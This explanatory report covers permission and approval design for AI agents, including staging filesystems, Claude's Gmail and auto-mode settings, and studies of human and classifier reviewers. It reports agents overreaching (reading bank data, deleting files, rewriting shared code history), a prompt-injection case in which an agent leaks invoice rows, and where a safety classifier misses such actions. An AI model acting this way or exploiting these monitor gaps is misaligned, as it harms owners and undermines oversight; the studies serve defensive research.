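Zhong and colleagues then built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes in a separate staging area. The agent sees the changed files, but the user's real files stay the same until the user accepts the changes. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what the command changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. Reading a password file can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files. The agent can't accept its own changes or approve its own requests.

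In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. For example, a tool meant to check code for errors deleted some of it. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the remaining three it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the real files were still intact and the user could reject the changes.

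On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded about equally often with YoloFS (99%) and without it (98%), and YoloFS cut the average number of requests to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Those averages leave out the final review, so YoloFS moves some of the user's work to the end of the session. The test projects were tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code in the damage tests, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. In a large project, the user might miss a deleted folder in a long list of changes.

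Nadia's designer can apply the same idea to her other tools.

- The assistant saves a reply as a draft, and Nadia presses "send" in her mail app.
- The deletion tool moves files to the trash and has no option to empty it.
- The gate holds outgoing mail for a minute so that she can stop it.
- The gate takes a snapshot before any bulk change and stores it where the agent can't delete it.

Delayed sending doesn't replace approval, because the message goes out unless Nadia stops it. It suits a message she dictated word for word better than one the assistant composed. Moving a folder to the trash doesn't quite fulfill a request to delete it permanently. If Nadia only wants to free up space, she loses nothing by waiting 30 days for the trash to empty. But if she wants the contents gone before she sells her laptop, the assistant needs to delete the folder permanently, with slow confirmation.

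### Claude's permissions in Gmail

Anthropic's Gmail connection for Claude uses some of these methods. Claude became able to send email in August 2026, and TechRadar reported that many users worried it would send messages they hadn't seen. According to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*, published in September, read-only tools default to "Always allow", and tools that write or delete default to "Needs approval". Users can change these settings or block a tool.

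Anthropic's *Gmail* lists tools for saving drafts and moving messages to the trash, but none for deleting messages permanently. If a user approves an action by mistake, the agent therefore can't permanently delete an email right away, although it can still send one.

The default treats adding a label and forwarding a message alike, since both change something. Nadia could loosen the setting for labeling and archiving but still require approval for sending and forwarding.

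Claude also has an Auto mode, in which it can send mail without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* warns that "the check can miss risky actions".

### When a question is worth its cost

A designer can estimate whether a confirmation is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it goes ahead, d the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, and c the cost of asking. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the owner pays c and still suffers the mistakes that she misses, so the expected cost is

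c + p × L × (1 − d).

Asking is cheaper when

p × L × d > c.

The table applies this rule to Nadia's last three requests. The numbers are invented, and c is higher for the contract and the folder because a slow confirmation takes more of her time.

| Request | p | L | c | p × L × d if d = 0.8 | p × L × d if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | 2% | $1 | $0.20 | $0.016: don't ask | $0.002: don't ask |
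| Send a contract | 2% | $500 | $2 | $8: ask | $1: don't ask |
| Delete a folder for good | 1% | $5,000 | $2 | $40: ask | $5: ask |

When Nadia catches eight mistakes in ten, the rule gives the same result as the permission tiers. When she catches only one in ten, asking about the contract costs more than it saves, but sending it without asking is still risky, with an expected loss of $10 each time. Under the rule, the assistant should still ask about the folder, but asking reduces the $50 expected loss by only $5. A designer who suspects that d is low should therefore try to reduce L. If the folder goes to the trash and restoring it would take $20 worth of Nadia's time, p × L × d is at most $0.20, and the assistant no longer needs to ask.

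If d is zero, asking is never worthwhile under this rule. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly concludes, in more general terms, that a question has no information value if the answer doesn't change what the agent believes, what it may do, or the value of its next actions.

The rule assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct action or gives a harmful answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) drops this assumption. Its robot can diagnose a fault itself or ask a person, who answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. If the robot's own diagnosis is right 40% of the time, acting on it has an expected loss of 7.0 and asking has one of 5.4, so the robot should ask. At 80%, the losses are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. A higher penalty for asking favours acting.

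Nadia's assistant shouldn't calculate p before each action. A model that has misunderstood a request may still give a low estimate of p, and a successful prompt injection can raise the true value from 1% to nearly 100% without changing the model's estimate. The designer can instead use the formula to decide which tools need confirmation, then write the result into the gate as a fixed rule.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of when to interrupt a long task. Errors carry forward, so an agent that gets each of eight shopping steps right 87.5% of the time completes all eight correctly only about 34% of the time. If the user checks only at the end, she may have to search the whole history for the first mistake and wait while the agent redoes everything after it.

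Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimise the user's expected time. Suppose she last checked step i and will next check step j. Let T(k) be the shortest expected time from step k to the end, and qₘ the chance that the first error is at step m. The expected time is then

confirmation time + P(no error) × T(j) + Σ qₘ × (diagnosis + correction + redoing + T(m − 1)),

where the sum runs over the steps from i + 1 to j. The model works backwards from the last step and picks the best next checkpoint for each starting point.

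In a test with 48 participants and simulated agents, these checkpoints reduced the average completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred them. The comparison used only trials that contained an error. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early, but made the task 4.5% slower when it came late. They would save less time with an agent that rarely makes mistakes, and would only add time to a run without errors.

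Zhou and colleagues measure loss only in time, whereas the p × L × d rule covers any kind of loss. They also assume that the agent can redo a wrong step, which is true of filling a shopping cart before checkout but not of sending a contract. Their model assumes that users notice an error whenever they check, which means setting d to 1, but participants in their preliminary study overlooked an error in 5 of 40 trials. For high-stakes actions, they suggest mandatory checkpoints however accurate the agent seems, which is similar to slow confirmation.

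## How well people and models judge what needs approval

A confirmation protects Nadia only if she notices when something is wrong. The decision rule for confirmations used d for the chance that she notices, and asking about the contract was worthwhile only if d was above 0.2. Much of the recent evidence on d comes from coding agents, which ask for approval far more often than a personal agent with permission tiers would.

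### People and a classifier on the same commands

Claude Code used to ask users to approve its commands by default. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which Claude also has for email, the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode a classifier, a model that labels each action as safe or risky, reviews actions instead of the user. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's explanation of the change, reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness, but users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. About 62% of users had also switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

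Anthropic then hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The classifier reviewed the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
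|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. If a block from either had been enough to stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

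Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer, so an independent replication would be useful. The gap is too large for a small bias to explain, but the test favoured the classifier in some ways. The testers were not risking their own files, which may have made them less careful. A reviewer could tell that the commands were dangerous without knowing what a particular user wanted. The test also scored reviewers only on dangerous commands, so one that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

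Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. A model graded the harm.

An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested auto mode against prompt injection. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, so there were few successful attacks left for the classifier to stop.

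### How the classifier works and what it misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier. The agent doesn't need its approval to read files, search them or edit them inside the project folder. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations so they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the tools' output, which may contain injected instructions.

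The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter told to err on the side of blocking. The second reasons about any flagged action before deciding whether to block it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

| Test | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
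|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Allowed the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Allowed the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Somebody noticed each of those 52 actions, either when an employee refused it or when a later review flagged it. Overreach that nobody noticed could also be harder for a classifier to catch.

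In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, it accepted a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Nadia's assistant could make the same mistake by treating "sort out my inbox" as permission to permanently delete old mail. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

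The August version has more information, such as whether a code repository is public. In tests with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Yan cites an outside stress test in which automated permission systems missed some cases when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, which people also use for email and documents, but the published comparison covers only Claude Code.

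### Yan's study of everyday tasks

Besides testing whether a model could label tools, Yan ran a user study in August 2026 that is closer to Nadia's situation. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

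Each participant used one of three permission systems. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second group, Claude Sonnet 5 had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight and leaving ten for the participant to decide. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

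| System | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

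The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. In the private information category, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without blocking any necessary actions, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

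It isn't clear why people in this group approved more of what they saw. Part of the difference could come from who saw the prompts, since anyone who chose "never" for a category saw none from it. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Yan also recruited some participants for this group alone, after the random assignment ended. Without them, the gap was larger, at 25.0 points.

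Automated review had a different weakness. The model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, but they approved almost half of them, so a better detector would not have helped these participants.

Some of the approvals may have been reasonable. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, 88% of the people who reviewed every action agreed. An owner who accepts a useful suggestion has authorised it, so counting every such approval as a failure is too strict. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, participants had said how an assistant should handle various actions. People in the standing-rules group later approved 24 of the 56 prompts they received for overreach that they had said the assistant should never carry out.

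One of the seven actions was the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, which resembles Nadia's request to delete a folder. The approval rate was 35% among people who reviewed every action, 36% with automated review and 59% with standing rules. The participants had no real files or money at risk, so they might be more careful at home. They reported feeling in control under all three systems, so an owner's confidence is weak evidence of how well a permission system protects her.

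### Whether models know when to ask

A personal agent also has to decide when to consult its owner about actions the gate allows. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this with 156 short scenarios. Each contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model must choose to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

The benchmark includes 48 matched pairs, each designed to differ in one feature: whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake, whether the action is reversible, or who will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files. The agent proposes to move a thumbnail to the trash in one version and to delete it permanently in the other.

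Three computer science students labelled the 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79. The ten models matched the majority label in 50.6% to 73.4% of the scenarios that had one. A simple keyword rule matched it in 69.1%, a higher share than eight of the ten models did. Under this rule, the agent asks for a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases, asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts.

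Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the benchmark, so the rule would probably do worse on new scenarios. It was meant to show that a high score does not require any understanding. The rule's decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs (19%), while the models responded to the changed feature in 46% to 71%. A developer who looked only at the overall score could choose a model that does not distinguish moving something to the trash from deleting it permanently.

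The format of the question also affected whether models chose to act. Pochampally presented 48 scenarios in five equivalent formats, for example with the options in a different order or with no list of options. Across formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, with the other models in between.

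Every model also chose to consult the user less often when doing the task with tools than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgements but stopped to ask the user in only 4.2% of the tasks. The task version did not show the proposed action or mention permission, so it is unclear which change caused the drop. The gap is still a reason not to choose a model for Nadia's assistant by asking it what it would do. AuthorizationBench found less overreach in runs where the agent consulted the user, so an agent that seldom asks may overreach more.

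The models did much better with explicit rules. Three of them received a written policy that determined the right answer, and they were 97.3% to 100% accurate. All six of their errors were unnecessary questions. This favours fixed rules, such as permission tiers, over leaving the choice to the model.

Pochampally also looked at what the agent did after the user answered its question with a plain "yes". When the agent had asked only whether to go ahead, it acted in 117 of 120 cases. When it had asked about timing, it acted in only a third, since "yes" does not answer "now or tomorrow?". An agent should therefore ask the user to confirm one specific action.

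Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 6,623 reported failures. In 4.2% of these, the agent took a consequential action without asking, and in 1.2% it asked unnecessarily. These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents make either mistake. Many of the posts came from coding communities, and people are probably less likely to write about an unnecessary question than about a deleted database.

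The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated unnecessary questions among the least serious failures, at 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. They considered a failure to ask more serious and hard to notice. This supports asking when the choice is close, but the rating doesn't measure whether a needless question makes the owner read the next one less carefully.

### Showing effects in place of commands

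An approval request may not contain the information the owner needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but an injected instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so a careful user could approve the request.

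Eighty volunteers each reviewed 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. They used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
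| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last interface showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether this was allowed.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the effect may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each interface.

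The better interfaces also took about twice as long as the short description. The extra time would be tiring for every archived newsletter but is reasonable for a contract. Half of the requests in the study were forbidden, which may have kept people suspicious. Nadia would see mostly legitimate requests and might read the same screen less carefully.

Software also has to work out the effect correctly before stating it. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations. They did not test how people respond to a wrong summary, which could reassure someone who would otherwise have checked. The summary should therefore link to the records behind it.

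Nadia's gate already describes an outgoing email in plain words, but it could also track where the attachment came from. It might then show her the message "This file includes text from your doctor's letter." She could recognise the mistake without opening the file or working out what the assistant had done.

### Fewer prompts, delay and effort

People pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times, an effect called habituation. The testers who approved more of the dangerous commands late in a session fit this pattern. Fewer prompts should help, but in Yan's study the group with automated review saw 10 prompts per person and did no better than the group that saw 18. The sessions may have been too short for a difference in fatigue to appear.

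Researchers tested ways to counter habituation long before personal agents existed. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) asked people to review online games, one of which seemed to require new software. A realistic installation window appeared, which for some participants listed the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft" instead of "Microsoft".

Some versions of the window disabled the install button for a few seconds while the publisher's name gradually appeared. Others made people move the mouse across the name or retype it before installing. People could always refuse without waiting. The preferred designs reduced the share of people who took the riskier option by up to half.

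In another of their experiments, people dismissed the same window many times before its text changed to include important information. Those who saw the preferred designs were two to three times as likely to notice the change as those who saw an ordinary window.

*Harder to Ignore?*, the follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, varied the number of repetitions. With an ordinary window, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to a third. Windows with a delay did better than ordinary ones, but repetition weakened some of them too. Repetition did not weaken two designs that made people interact with the changed text.

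*Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that small changes in a warning's appearance helped users heed it 20% more of the time. People who get used to everyday notifications can also tune out a rare security warning, depending on how similar the two look. A request for Nadia to confirm a permanent deletion should therefore look different from her calendar reminders.

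None of these experiments involved AI agents. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend deliberate friction for agents, such as having users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. The paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions but did not test one.

The case for a waiting period in slow confirmation is therefore indirect, and the case for requiring effort from the user is somewhat stronger. Nadia can ignore the screen during a ten-second delay, but if she has to type the folder's name before the assistant deletes it, she at least has to read the name. She may still have forgotten what is in the folder, so the screen should also list some of its contents.

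Bravo-Lillo and colleagues expected people to find retyping annoying and suggested reserving it for severe consequences. Their delays lasted only seconds, so the experiments provide no evidence about hour-long waits like Apple's.

### Who should make the decision

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people must stay involved because only the agent's owner knows what she intended. A request usually leaves things out, and a more capable model can't recover a fact it never received. They also argue that an attacker who can manipulate the agent's model may be able to manipulate the model that checks it.

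The argument that a classifier may lack information the user has is convincing. A classifier can recognise a command that wipes a disk, because that is dangerous for almost anyone, but perhaps only Nadia knows that her client asked on the phone for a different version of the contract. The argument that a classifier can be manipulated is weaker, because designers can keep hostile text away from it, as Anthropic does, and attackers can deceive people too.

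In April 2026, Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent products and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was running. They took this as evidence that the industry had learned to rely on people, but Anthropic changed its default four months later, which weakens that evidence. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that frequent requests turn users into "OK-button machines", and they want better approval systems rather than just more questions.

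Supporters of automatic review can reply that an owner who approves everything without reading isn't really making the decisions. Nadia could also let a classifier approve routine actions, much as she might let an accountant file her taxes. This is reasonable if she understands what she has delegated and can take it back. But even if the classifier rarely makes mistakes, its approval is not the same as hers. If it lets the assistant publish her travel plans, she may object even if most owners would have happily shared theirs.

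Mitchell and colleagues add that constantly supervising automated systems can weaken the attention and skill the supervisor needs. This supports leaving routine checks to software, but it also means Nadia may be out of practice when the software refers a difficult case to her.

A designer can combine the two reviewers, and it matters who can overrule whom. If an action needs both to agree, a mistake gets through only when both miss it. Let a be the share of bad actions that the owner approves and m the share that the classifier misses. If their errors are independent, the share that gets through is

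a × m.

Multiplying the 35% approval rate for the timesheet deletion by the classifier's 17% miss rate for overreach gives about a 6% chance that both reviewers would miss an overreaching action. But the figures come from different tasks, and the errors may not be independent, because both reviewers could miss an action that sounds close to what the owner asked for.

If the classifier only refers suspicious actions to the owner, she can still approve them. In Yan's automated review, the model flagged every overreach action, but people let 46% through. If the model could have blocked actions itself, it would have stopped all seven overreach actions. It would also have stopped three of the 11 actions that the tasks required, because it had flagged those too.

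For Nadia, the classifier could block a narrow set of clearly dangerous actions, such as sending passwords to an unknown address, and add a warning to other suspicious requests. If it blocks something she wants, she can do it herself. The classifier should never be able to approve an irreversible action in her place.

### Rare, irreversible personal actions

We can't tell from the coding figures how often Nadia would catch a mistake. Developers may see dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while permission tiers might leave her with three slow confirmations a week. She would also be reading about her own contract or folder in plain words. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, so seeing few prompts doesn't guarantee attention.

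Yan's results are closer to Nadia's case because the participants and tasks were ordinary. People refused the permanent deletion 41% to 65% of the time, depending on the permission system. Under the decision rule, asking Nadia about the contract would be worthwhile even if she caught only 41% of mistakes. The uncertainty is considerable because the deletion involved one invented file in a session of about 11 minutes.

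None of these studies reproduced the conditions in which mistakes are rare and spread over months. Suppose Nadia confirms three actions a week and 2% of the requests are wrong. She would see about three bad requests a year, with around 50 good ones between them. Bad requests were far more common in the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues. Anthropic's testers each saw only one dangerous command, but within a single session. Over months, Nadia could develop a habit of approving requests even if no single day is tiring.

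The classifier's 89% also may not hold outside coding. Its rules covered things like code repositories and cloud storage, so it might miss a wrong client or an outdated contract. Its problems with consent probably carry over, because people are as vague about their mail as about their code.

The vendor could measure d directly. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. Nadia's assistant could show her one false request a month, which the gate would never carry out, and tell her immediately afterwards that it was a test. If she caught nine of the 12 requests in a year, her true rate could still be anywhere from about 47% to 91%, so the vendor would learn little about her alone. By running the same test with thousands of consenting owners, a vendor could compare a countdown with retyping, or showing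 a command with stating its effect, on the rare personal decisions that the existing experiments leave out.
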